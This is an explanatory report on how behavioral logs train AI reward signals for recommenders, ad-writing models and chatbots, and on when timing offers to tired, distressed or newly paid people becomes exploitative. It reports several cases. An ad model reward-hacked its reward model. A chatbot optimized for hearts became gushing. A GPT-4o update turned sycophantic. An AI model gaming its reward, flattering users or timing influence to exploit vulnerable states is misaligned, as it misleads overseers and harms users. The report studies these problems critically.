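# Exploitative timing in behavioral data used to train AI reward signals

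## How do clicks and purchases become a reward signal?

Recommender systems pick the next video, song, product or post a person sees. They learn mostly from records of what people did before, as do the models that place and write advertisements, the systems that decide when to send phone notifications, and a growing number of chatbots. Companies gather billions of these records because people produce them with no extra effort. When someone clicks, buys or keeps watching, a server records it, and engineers treat the action as evidence of what that person likes.

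That reading can be wrong because people's states change from hour to hour. Someone who is exhausted, upset or newly paid may be in a *vulnerable state*, a temporary condition in which they make choices they would not endorse once it has passed. If an earlier system tended to reach people in such states, its records mix what people want with when they were easiest to influence, and a model trained on those records learns from both.

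### One record, from screen to training

Suppose a shopping app sends a woman a discount on headphones at 11:40 on a Thursday night. A program chose the recipient, the product and the time. A *policy* is the rule that decides what to show or say in each situation, and it is usually a trained model. The *logging policy* is the one that was running when the data was collected. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) treat the situation as the user plus the circumstances, such as the time of day and the day of the week. Logging policies often choose partly at random. An action's *propensity* is the probability that the policy took it in a given situation. If the app would have sent the discount on nine out of ten such Thursdays, the propensity is 0.9. An analyst who has the propensities can work out afterwards which actions the policy favored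 in which situations.

Whether the woman buys the headphones or ignores the message, the app stores a row. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio et al., 2026) describes such a row as a user, an item and a set of attributes, including the type of action and the time. A *behavioral log* is a collection of these rows, showing what a system showed a person, when, and what the person then did. Industrial logs are detailed. *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026) describes data from a Chinese short-video company that includes watch time, likes, ad clicks, cart additions and purchases, all timestamped and kept in one record per user.

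Her purchase is *implicit feedback*, an action that engineers read as a sign of preference without asking for her opinion. A star rating would be explicit feedback. Mancino and colleagues caution that implicit signals give only indirect evidence of preference, and that a missing action does not show dislike. For example, the woman may have ignored a message because she was asleep.

Engineers next train a *reward model*, which scores outputs or actions so that the scores can train another model. In the simplest case, it learns from the log to predict a person's action, such as how likely they are to buy a given item at a given hour. Engineers then adjust a new policy until it picks actions that the reward model scores highly. Once the new policy goes live, it becomes the logging policy for the next round.

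The log records the hour, and perhaps the scrolling speed, and a model may be able to infer from either that a person was tired, even though no column records tiredness. An input that reveals an unrecorded state in this way is called a *proxy feature*. The log can also mislead in two separate ways. *Sampling bias* means that some moments appear in the log far more often than they occur in people's lives, as when an app sends most of its offers at night. *Label bias* means that the recorded action differs systematically from what the person endorses, as when the log records a purchase that a typical buyer regrets by the next morning. A music app that people open mainly in the evening could have plenty of sampling bias but hardly any label bias, if they still like the songs the next day.

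These learning methods differ in what the program observes and what it can influence. In supervised prediction, every training example comes with its answer, and the model's predictions don't affect which examples arrive. A bandit chooses an action and, according to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), observes only that action's reward, so the app has no data on whether the woman would have bought the headphones at noon. A contextual bandit takes the situation into account before choosing, as an ad server does when it matches an ad to a web page, but as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, its choice doesn't influence the next situation. Full reinforcement learning drops that restriction and adds up reward over a whole sequence. If a midnight message makes somebody lose sleep, and lost sleep makes tomorrow's message work better, a reinforcement learner can pick up this connection,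 which the bandit framework can't represent.

### AdLlama

Meta has used this whole process in a commercial product. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisements. An advertiser enters ad text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run.

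The labels came from an older Facebook tool that let advertisers enter several human-written versions of the same ad. The team had each version's click-through rate, which is clicks divided by impressions (the number of times the ad appeared on a screen). They kept English texts with at least 2,000 impressions and formed about 7 million pairs that differed only in the body text, with the same image, title and targeting criteria. The version with the higher click-through rate counted as the preferred one. Chatbot developers usually pay raters to compare two answers, but these preferences came from thousands of Facebook users clicking on ads or scrolling past them.

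The reward model gives every text a score. Training moves the scores until they fit the recorded winners as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two ads with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring ad's chance to about 73%. The finished model picked the winner in about 57% of the pairs the team had held back from training. This makes it a weak predictor for any single pair, but a small edge can add up over hundreds of thousands of pairs.

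For the fine-tuning step the team started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already learned to imitate well-made ads. The model writes a text, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization makes high-scoring texts more likely. The quantity it maximizes is

score − β × (drift from the starting model) − α × (length of the text)

where β and α set the weight of each penalty. The length penalty is there because the model otherwise tended to write long ads. Even with both penalties, the score kept rising after a certain point while the texts grew repetitive or irrelevant. This is reward hacking, or overoptimization: the writing model had begun to exploit errors in the reward model. The team chose an earlier checkpoint with the help of a second reward model and a small round of human ratings. Although all this goes by the name of reinforcement learning,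 each ad gets one score and has no effect on the next prompt, so the problem has the shape of a contextual bandit. It was also a single round on old data. The team did not feed the results of AdLlama's own ads back into training.

In a ten-week live test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. Together they produced about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% of impressions (p = 0.0296). The reported standard error implies a 95% interval from a little under 1% to about 13%, so the rate fairly certainly rose, though by an unclear amount. Clicks rose, while the number of impressions showed no clear change. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that they liked the suggestions.

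So a model trained on old clicks can get more new ones. The experiment did not measure whether the people who clicked were glad of it afterwards.

### From clicks to purchases

Advertisers want purchases, but these are too sparse to give a steady signal, so Jiang and colleagues used the click-through rate as a proxy. At the Chinese search company Baidu, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, dealt with this sparsity by training one model to predict purchases and another to learn from the predictions. Their ad-writing system, also named RELATE, is rewarded for its predicted click-through conversion rate, roughly the chance that a viewer will click the ad and then buy or do whatever else the advertiser counts as a conversion. It also receives rewards for quality and a penalty for stock phrases. The team worked with 400,000 search ads. In a live test, the system's conversion rate was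 9.19% higher than that of an older production model. A version that learned only by imitation had gained 5.25%.

The team also added the rewards one at a time. With rewards for length and format only, the predicted conversion rate was 0.128%. Adding the conversion reward raised it to 0.450%, but the diversity score fell from 0.478 to 0.211, and the score for semantic quality, which covers correctness, relevance and the avoidance of risky or misleading claims, fell from 0.881 to 0.658. The full system raised semantic quality to 0.939, but its predicted conversion rate at the same point in training was 0.203%. Most of the increase in predicted conversions disappeared once the model also had to be accurate and varied. These are model scores, not real sales, but they suggest that rewarding purchases without also rewarding accuracy and variety can make both worse.

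Click data from rarely seen ads is also noisy. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, trained a similar system for an Alibaba shopping platform and found that the model learned very little from pairs from items with at most 100 views. It ranked test pairs correctly 52.3% of the time after training on those pairs, compared with 57.6% after training on pairs from items with more than 500 views. More views reduce this error because it is random, but they don't correct labels that are consistently biased in one direction.

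### Chatbots

Conversations contain few clicks, so chatbot developers have looked for other signals. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to a reply from Meta's assistant. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained the chatbot partly on its scores. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them. The team chose hearts in part because users who gave them were more likely to be active in their second week. They also found that hearts were more common in certain conversations, including ones about bonding with the AI, and often marked a warm end to a chat. Under strong optimization, the model began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!".

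In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the new reward as one of several changes that may have contributed. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and ships a new version of its agent as often as every five hours, so the new policy becomes the logging policy several times a day.

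In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested signals that people give off just by reading, without pressing a heart or thumb. Their data cover 59 paid online workers and 1,336 multi-turn question tasks, during which software logged mouse position and used the webcam to estimate where the person was looking. In 695 of the tasks, the workers compared two answers side by side. A reward model that had only the text predicted their choice 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that also used the reading traces, such as how long people spent on each answer and how far down they got, reached 64%. Removing the mouse data reduced accuracy more than removing the gaze data.

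Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. Another language model judged answer quality on a ten-point scale. The average gain was 0.12 with the text-only reward model and 0.35 with the best version, which used no gaze data and was 63% accurate. The 64% version produced a gain of only 0.19. Better prediction of preferences did not reliably produce better answers, though there were too few workers for either figure to be strong evidence. Any website can record mouse movements, and Chang and colleagues worry that companies will do so without consent. ImplicitRM, a 2026 method, already trains reward models on clicks and copied text. Reading time may reflect tiredness as well as interest, so data that helps predict preference could also be a proxy feature for a vulnerable state.

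### Who chose the moment

Douglas and colleagues use the example of a recommendation on a streaming service's home page. The user decides when to open the app, and the policy selects only what to show there. A notification system also selects when to send the notification, and an ad delivery system selects who sees which ad and when.

Some logs preserve a little of this history. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 4.79 billion events from Yandex's music service, each with a flag that shows whether the listener found the track independently or the recommender served it. Recommendations drove 48.74% of the listens. The flag is useful and rare enough that Ploshkin and colleagues present it as a distinguishing feature, but it doesn't record the condition the listener was in.

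AdLlama's training data had the same gap. The older Facebook tool automatically tested versions of an ad and optimized for the one that engaged people most, rather than splitting impressions evenly and waiting for the results. Two texts in a pair shared their targeting criteria, but they may have been shown to different people or at different hours. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks to the wording, but elsewhere in the same paper they more accurately describe the click-through rate as a summary of how an ad interacts with "both the delivery system and Facebook users". AdLlama controls an ad's wording and not its timing, but the scores it learned from may partly reflect when the delivery system showed each ad.

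Mancino and colleagues point out that most offline research on recommenders assumes past interactions are a meaningful proxy for what users prefer. They add that this assumption neglects exposure bias, which arises because people can respond only to what a system shows them, and the influence of recommendations on later behavior. Douglas and colleagues study how the logging policy shapes the data, yet they still describe the reward as a "binary preference signal". In the headphones example, the app set the time at 11:40 at night, but the training data will treat the purchase as evidence of the woman's preferences.

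## When is good timing exploitative?

Most good timing is harmless. A florist who advertises in the week before Mother's Day reaches people when they are most likely to buy, and few of them mind. The app that offers headphones at 11:40 at night may be no different, if its customers simply have more time to shop then. *Exploitative timing* requires all of the following:

- The person is in a temporary state, such as fatigue or distress, that changes what they choose.
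- The system acts at that moment because the state makes the person more likely to comply.
- The person ends up worse off by their own later judgment.

An *endorsed choice* is a choice the person still approves of after the state has passed. If the woman is still glad to have her headphones a week later, the app has not exploited her, however tired she was.

Researchers more often write about manipulation, which overlaps with exploitative timing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) finds that definitions of manipulation draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses covertness, describing manipulation as working without a person's full awareness. Exploitative timing can be open, since a gambler may know exactly why the casino sends a text on Friday evening and still go. The Stanford Encyclopedia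 of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) also notes that manipulation can seem wrong even when it benefits its target, as with some nudges toward healthier choices. Exploitative timing, by contrast, always harms the person in some way.

### Does anyone have to intend it?

The shopping company's engineers rewarded purchases, the log contained more purchases late at night, and the model learned to send offers then. This could happen without anyone at the company deciding to target tired people.

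Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes a similar case. An imaginary engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to find videos and ads that interest people, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing propaganda for insurrection alongside gun ads, because even people who find the videos repulsive keep watching. The engineer never intended this, and the algorithm has no intentions. Still, a definition of manipulation that ignores intent and asks only whether something bypasses a person's reasoning would be too broad. For example, Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who resembles his ex-partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has not manipulated him, even though seeing the stranger's face bypassed his reasoning.

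The Cardiff solution is to ask why the influence is there. The algorithm shows propaganda partly because propaganda keeps people watching against their better judgment, whereas the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel doesn't explain why the face looks as it does. The "because" in the definition of exploitative timing can be understood in the same way. A model that has only learned a correlation can meet that condition, as long as the person's state helped produce the correlation.

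Sometimes the buyer's state doesn't affect the purchase. Perhaps most late-night headphone buyers are parents who shop once their children are asleep, and who would happily have bought at noon if they'd been free. The model would still learn to send offers at 11:40 p.m., and the log would look much the same. To test whether the model's timing depends on tiredness, engineers could change how simulated people respond when tired, retrain the model and see whether its timing changes. Carroll and colleagues discuss a related test of whether a system adapts its behavior in ways that preserve its influence over a person.

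They use the test to detect intent in a sense that doesn't imply the system has a mind. On one definition they review, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A model that picks the hour with the highest predicted sales arguably intends the sale in this sense. It need not foresee that tiredness will cause the sale, because it may have only the hour as input. Requiring that foresight would excuse every model that relies on a proxy feature.

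Exploitative timing doesn't require long-term planning either. Even a contextual bandit can learn to reach someone who is already tired, because that takes only one step, whereas Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender can't make someone addicted in one step.

Intent matters more when people are deciding whom to blame. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that foreseeable harm, as in negligence law, could stand in for an AI system's intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view, that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. A company that trains a model on midnight purchases without checking whether buyers regretted them could be careless in this way without intending harm.

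### Three pairs of cases

Suppose a supermarket and a lender both message a man on the day his wages arrive, because people who have just been paid say yes more often. He buys rice and vegetables, and a week later he is still glad he did. He also takes out a high-interest loan for a television, because his balance looks healthy and the repayments look easy. By the third week he is struggling with the repayments and wishes he had never seen the offer. Only the lender has exploited him. But if he had used the loan to clear a more expensive debt, and would do so again, the lender's timing would have been fine. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists vulnerability and the reversibility of an action among the factors that can make an acceptable nudge impermissible. An unwise grocery order wastes the money from one shop, while the loan commits him to months of repayments, so the lender has more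 reason to check whether he is likely to regret accepting.

Suppose a distressed teenager is scrolling at one in the morning, and a platform that can infer her distress could show her a crisis helpline or a skin cream. Her distress makes her more likely to tap on either one. It also makes the helpline more useful to her, while the cream only seems more useful than it would on a good day. She is much more likely to endorse having called the helpline than having bought the cream.

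Even well-meant support can come at the wrong time. According to *The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research*, evidence on suicide-prevention support delivered in the moment is scarce, although an earlier review found promising results in the ten studies that had tested it. In a small trial described in *Relational Ecological Momentary Assessment*, people with depressive symptoms received prompts to seek support. They found the prompts better timed and more helpful when they had just reported needing support than when the app had responded to signs of distress. The trial's own report, *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, suggests that the question about need may have measured readiness to accept help rather than vulnerability. Detecting a person's distress therefore doesn't show whether they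 want anything from the platform.

The timing of help and exploitation matches most closely when a person has a craving. Some health apps send support when a person is at risk, a design called a just-in-time adaptive intervention. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* explains that these apps look for times when people are vulnerable to harm or open to change, and are able and willing to use the support. *A Gambling Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention (GamblingLess: In-The-Moment)* describes a trial of such an app for gamblers and treats craving as a trigger for gambling. A casino with the same data could send a free bet at the same moment.

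An app that prompts a smoker during a craving is trying to counteract the craving, while a casino that offers a gambler a free bet during a craving profits from it. The smoker also installed the app in a calmer moment so that it would interrupt cravings. But some gamblers agreed to the casino's notifications too, and some enjoy their evening and don't regret it. The same free bet can therefore exploit one customer and not another, and a casino that records only the bets can't tell which customers it exploited.

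### Which choices should count?

All these verdicts depend on what the person thinks later, and it isn't obvious why that should count for more than what they thought at the time. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) addresses the general problem. Standard welfare economics judges what is good for a person by their choices, which works badly when they choose one thing at noon and another at midnight.

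They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that an outside evaluator doesn't count as part of what the options are worth. Typical examples are the time of the decision, the way someone presents the options, and which option is the default. The analyst then selects a *welfare-relevant domain*, meaning the situations whose choices will count. Option x beats option y, written x P* y, if

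for every (X, d) in the domain where both x and y are available, the person does not choose y.

Suppose the woman would rather keep her $80 at noon but spends it on the headphones at 11:40 at night. If both choices count, neither option ranks above the other, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that ambiguity. Keeping the money ranks higher if the analyst excludes the night-time choice, and the headphones rank higher if the analyst excludes the noon choice. An app that offers the headphones only at night in effect excludes the noon choice, even though nobody decided to. Its log contains only the night-time choice, so the headphones appear to be her unambiguous preference.

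Some temporary states are part of the experience itself, not ancillary to it. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else makes the decision on the person's behalf, so that only conditions affecting the experience still matter. They include hunger among these, since a meal is a different experience for a hungry person, whoever orders it. Whether fatigue is ancillary depends on the purchase. It makes a taxi home more valuable to the woman, but not the headphones, which will arrive in two days, after she has slept. The same distinction explains the difference between the helpline and the skin cream.

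Bernheim and Rangel's main ground for letting an analyst exclude a choice is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, perhaps because they overlooked something, forgot a relevant fact or wrongly predicted the consequences. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, and are hurt by traffic from the right. We don't infer that they wanted an accident. In this framework, a *mistake* is a choice that someone makes under such suspect conditions and contradicts under sound ones.

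The evidence can be a simple test of what the person knew, or it can come from neuroscience. Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated use of an addictive substance disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when cues linked to the substance are present. They would therefore rely on choices people make away from those cues, including commitments made in advance. Their approach favors the smoker's decision to install the app over the decision to light up. If gambling cues work the same way, it also counts against bets that follow a casino's prompt.

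Two simpler grounds for excluding a choice are weak. The first is that it differs from what the person usually chooses. Bernheim and Rangel reply that there are many ways to count frequency, and that people may choose best under a rare condition. The problem is worse in a behavioral log, because the logging policy helped set the frequencies. The second ground is that the person says the choice shouldn't count. But that answer is itself a choice, made under its own condition. Bernheim and Rangel make this point about choices between future choices, and it applies equally to a judgment made the morning after.

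Regret therefore shows that two judgments conflict, but not which one is sound. The case for excluding the headphone purchase is much stronger if the woman misread the price or forgot that she already owned a pair. When the evidence is less clear, Bernheim and Rangel would provisionally exclude the choice as suspect, then check how much the conclusions change when they include it.

### The paternalism objection

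In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, the economist Robert Sugden rejects the idea that a person's calmer self has special authority. He discusses models that divide a person into a Planner, who thinks about the long run, and a series of Doers, who act from moment to moment. For Sugden, the continuing person consists of all the Doers together, and entrepreneurs don't respond to the Planner's preferences. On this view, the woman's tired self at midnight is still her, so she has no right to overrule it at breakfast.

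One can accept this and still object to the log, because if every self counts, so does the rested one, and data mostly from late at night leaves her out. The P* rule already counts the tired self's preferences. When a person chooses consistently within each condition, and could face the same options in all of them, x beats y only if every self prefers x. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) adds that Sugden's standard assumes people who are unsure of their future preferences will reject any self-constraint, but the smoker who installs the app is a counterexample.

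Later regret can also be mistaken. Someone who stayed out late at a concert may wake up exhausted and underrate the evening. In a reply to critics, Sugden argues that most normative behavioral economics relies on an "inner rational agent" with no grounding in psychology. Without such an agent, it is hard to see why the morning mood should better reflect what the person really wants.

This is a good argument against relying on regret alone, but it has less force where there is evidence of a misunderstanding. A borrower who mistook a monthly interest rate for an annual one was wrong by their own standards at the time, and we can see that without assuming an inner agent. In the concert case, by contrast, if the person understood the price and the late night, the two judgments simply conflict, and it is unclear whether anyone exploited them.

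Sugden also puts opportunity before welfare, so he cares most about which trades the woman was free to make. Even by that standard, a discount that expires at midnight gives her less opportunity than one that lasts until the following evening.

Analysts might also exclude whatever choices they dislike, which would affect poorer people most. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller called various sales practices manipulative, and Sarah Skwire, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. It is easy to make this mistake with payday loans, since a loan that looks foolish to a salaried economist may be the borrower's best option.

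Leaving a purchase out of the training data is a mild intervention, because the woman can still buy headphones whenever she likes and the company only declines to treat the sale as evidence of what she wants. But Skwire's warning still applies to how analysts choose which purchases to exclude. They need evidence about the person's condition and understanding, which neither the product nor the customer's income provides. The time of purchase is a poor substitute too, because a rule that dropped every purchase after midnight would also discard the considered choices of night-shift nurses, who may be wide awake then.

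## Do payday, fatigue and distress change what people choose?

Exploitative timing works only when a person's state changes what they choose. If a shopper would buy headphones as readily at noon as at midnight, an app gains nothing by choosing the moment. The evidence for such a change is much stronger for payday than for fatigue or distress, but payday is also the least clear case of people choosing badly.

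### Spending on payday

Lukas and Howard, in *Waiting for Payday, Again?*, analyzed six years of bank transactions from 67,370 regularly paid users of a British money-management app. Around payday, they spent 58% more than their daily average on online shopping and 73% more on clothing. Spending on dining and drinking rose by 44%, and cash withdrawals rose by 45%.

The method comes from two earlier studies and compares each person with themselves. In the version that Olafsson and Pagel (2016), in *The Liquid Hand-to-Mouth*, used, the equation is roughly

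spending on day t ÷ average daily spending = Σ βₖ × (1 if pay arrives k days from t, otherwise 0) + calendar effects + personal effect + error

where k runs from −7 to 7. The coefficient β₀ gives the rise on payday itself. If it is 0.7, a person who averages $100 a day spends about $170 on payday. The calendar effects allow for the fact that people may spend more on Fridays whether or not they have just been paid.

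The other study, *Harnessing naturally occurring data to measure the response of spending to income* (Gelman, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), followed about 23,000 Americans who received regular paychecks or Social Security payments. Their total spending rose by about 70% on the day the money arrived and stayed high for at least four more days. Part of the rise came from rent and other bills, which people schedule for days when they expect to have money. These recurring payments explained 40% of the rise, and probably more, because Gelman and colleagues counted a payment as recurring only if the amount matched to the cent. Spending on coffee and fast food, which people can easily spread over the month, rose very little. People with little cash accounted for most of the rise that bills didn't explain. People in the bottom third by savings had enough for five days of spending on average, compared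 with 159 days in the top third.

Olafsson and Pagel doubt that bills and a shortage of cash explain most of the effect. They used data from 2011 to 2015 from an app that a fifth of Icelandic households had. Spending rose on payday by 70% in the lowest tenth of incomes and 40% in the highest, and it rose in every category. Fewer than 3% of people had less than one day's spending left just before they were paid. Olafsson and Pagel conclude that many people follow rules of thumb about spending when money comes in, even if they have plenty saved.

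Some people may spend more when they are paid more often because they feel richer. In *The Impact of Payment Frequency on Consumer Spending and Subjective Wealth Perceptions*, De La Rosa and Tully analyzed the transactions of 30,828 consumers. After adjusting for income, they found that each extra day in a month on which money arrived was associated with about three more purchases. In their laboratory studies, participants who received smaller, more frequent payments felt wealthier and spent more, even when the comparison group had more money.

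### Having money and choosing badly

A spike in spending on payday does not mean that people are vulnerable then. A man who needs shoes on the 20th but can't afford them until he is paid on the 28th will show the same spike, and he is unlikely to regret the purchase.

In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) randomly assigned low-income US households to take an online survey before or after payday. They found no difference between the groups in cognitive performance, risk-taking or the quality of decisions. People surveyed before payday were more *present-biased* about money, meaning that they gave extra weight to getting it immediately, but not about when to do tasks that took effort. This suggests that they wanted the money sooner because they needed cash, not because they had lost self-control.

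If that is right, a lender might do better to send its offer a few days before payday, when a small sum now is worth more to the borrower. The offer could still be exploitative, but it would work mainly because the borrower is short of money.

Newly paid people seem less interested in protecting themselves from impatience. In *Patience Across Payday*, a preregistered experiment with 1,229 people, Dykstra (2024) offered participants a commitment that would bind them to being patient. Those who decided eight days before payday were 34% more likely to accept than those who decided one day after it. People who are short of money may be more aware that they will be tempted, or newly paid people may see no need for the protection. Either way, someone paid on the 1st might refuse a spending limit that day but want one on the 20th.

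People may also want different things at different points in the pay cycle. *Payday proximity changes consumer motives and behavior* (2010) describes studies by the marketing professors Himanshu Mishra and Arul Mishra. In one, 61 full-time workers recorded a month of purchases and labeled each as something they "aspired" to buy or "ought" to buy. The aspired share fell as more time passed after payday. In a second study, 152 people chose between products of the same price and size, such as chocolate cake and fruit salad, and the pattern was similar. Falling bank balances didn't explain the pattern. The samples are small, and a person who prefers cake after payday isn't necessarily making a mistake. But Himanshu Mishra used the result to suggest that companies advertise new products early in the month, when more customers have just been paid.

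Lukas and Howard provide the best sign that some payday spending is careless. Before people joined the budgeting app, their discretionary spending was 72% above average around payday. This fell to 60% in the month after joining and to 56% three months later. Among people who had used the app often and then stopped, spending three days after payday was 68% above average, compared with 20% among those still active. If looking at a bank balance is enough to shrink the spike, part of it may come from inattention. However, Lukas and Howard caution that people who sign up or log in may already want to spend less, and such people would probably have cut back without the app.

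### Tired people and blunt advertising

In July 2026, the advertising professor Matthew Pittman warned *Fortune* readers not to buy anything at 4 p.m. on a Friday (Pittman 2026, *Why Friday afternoon is the worst time to shop online*). He based the advice on three experiments he ran with Stan Li and Bixuan Sun. *Leveraging Explicit Conclusions to Manage Cognitive Load in Social Media Advertising* reports the experiments, which had 180, 275 and 293 participants.

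Half the participants in each experiment scrolled through Instagram for 30 seconds. Everyone then saw an Instagram ad for an eco-friendly product: laundry detergent sheets in the first experiment, a phone case in the second and a water bottle in the third. The ads listed the same environmental facts and differed only in the last line, which either invited readers to decide for themselves or told them that the brand was the best. People who had not been scrolling preferred the invitation to decide, while those who had been scrolling preferred to be told that the brand was the best. The scrollers found that claim more credible, which improved their view of the brand.

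Participants were assigned to scroll or not, so the experiments give reasonable evidence that a small mental load changes how people respond to an ad. They are much weaker evidence about Friday afternoons, because they tested the effect of half a minute on Instagram rather than a week of work, and nobody had to buy anything. Pittman also notes that the ads backed up their claims with real facts, and that the effect may not extend to health or financial products.

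The result is also hard to apply to timing because anyone who sees an ad in an Instagram feed has already been scrolling, so the loaded condition is the normal one at any hour. We may learn more from the experiments about which wording works in a feed than about when to show an ad. If the preference carries over to clicks, an ad-writing model such as AdLlama could learn to write blunt claims without choosing when ads appear.

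Earlier work by Pittman is consistent with this. *A psychology expert on advertising explains how social media can scatter your brain* (2023) reports experiments in which mentally drained people were more swayed by high like counts, to the point of clicking on ads for things they didn't need.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

*Decision fatigue* is the idea that making decisions tires people, so they put less effort into later ones. Its best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011) describes a study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso of more than 1,000 decisions made by eight judges over 50 days. The judges granted about 65% of requests right after a food break, almost none by the end of the session, and about 65% again after the next break.

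Critics soon offered explanations that don't involve tiredness. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. This ordering would produce a decline even if the judges never got tired, though a 20-point gap seems too small to account for the whole drop. Glöckner argued that if approvals take longer than refusals, and judges avoid starting a long case when a break is near, the last cases before each break will mostly be refusals.

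Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, studied the same setting again with new data from 2005 to 2008. Two of the four authors had worked on the original study. They found a similar but weaker decline, which remained when they controlled for whether a prisoner had a lawyer and when they analyzed prisoners with and without lawyers separately. They also tested several predictions of Glöckner's account and found little support for them. So some decline probably exists in these courts, but the cause could be hunger or a bad mood rather than tiredness.

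The broader theory of *ego depletion*, in which each act of self-control drains a limited supply, has done badly in tests. Risely's *Decision fatigue* reports a 2016 replication in which 23 laboratories ran one preregistered procedure on 2,141 people. The average effect was d = 0.04 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.15), where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations and 0.2 is usually considered small.

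The most careful field test, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), also found no effect. It used 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, handled by 174 nurses. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to these data. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and fall back more often on their own most common rating.

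The main comparison used the early afternoon, when two shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had been working for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had been working for just over half an hour. Both groups took calls from the same queue in near-random order. The morning nurses' urgency ratings were higher by only d = 0.05, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.102. A second comparison, of calls before and after breaks, found small effects in the opposite direction to the one predicted. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one.

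The study was designed to detect an effect of d = 0.20, so it is good evidence against an effect that large or larger in this setting. Tiny effects remain possible, and a company that sends hundreds of millions of notifications might profit from one. Trained nurses following a structured procedure may also resist fatigue better than someone shopping in bed.

Andersson and colleagues then analyzed the data by time of day, as earlier researchers often had. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Decision fatigue could explain the rise, but so could sicker callers in the evening, and the opening hours of local clinics also affect who calls. A late-night rise in the shopping app's sales is just as hard to interpret.

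Other studies do report effects of fatigue. According to The Decision Lab's *Why do we make worse decisions at the end of the day?*, *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 studies, and 45% of the tests were significant. Chance alone would produce about 5%. However, few researchers in this field preregister their analyses, and Andersson and colleagues argue that the freedom to choose a measure after the fact makes positive results easy to find.

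Two results from finance are harder to dismiss. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* reports the effect among bank credit officers. An electronic system set the order of their cases, so they could not have left the hard ones until last. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which became less accurate as analysts issued more of them in a day. The review covers 23 articles, more than half of them from healthcare, and none is about shoppers.

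Even if decision fatigue is real, it may not make people buy more. Tired judges supposedly refused parole, which left prisoners where they were. The Decision Lab describes surgeons who were 33% less likely to schedule an operation for patients they saw near the end of a shift. In both cases, fatigue supposedly made people stick with the status quo. For someone offered a discount on headphones, the easy option is to ignore it. Fatigue might help a video app that plays the next episode automatically, or a subscription that renews unless the customer cancels, more than it helps a shop that needs the customer to act.

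### Distress and lost sleep

Distress is hard to study in ordinary life because the events that upset people often cost them money too. After a drought, for example, a farmer may choose a small payment today over a larger one next month because the family needs food. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* describes a laboratory study designed to avoid this problem. The researchers varied participants' starting income and how it then changed. All payments were earnings within the experiment, so a shortage of cash at home couldn't explain a change in behavior. Participants whose income fell became more impatient, demanding more to wait for a reward.

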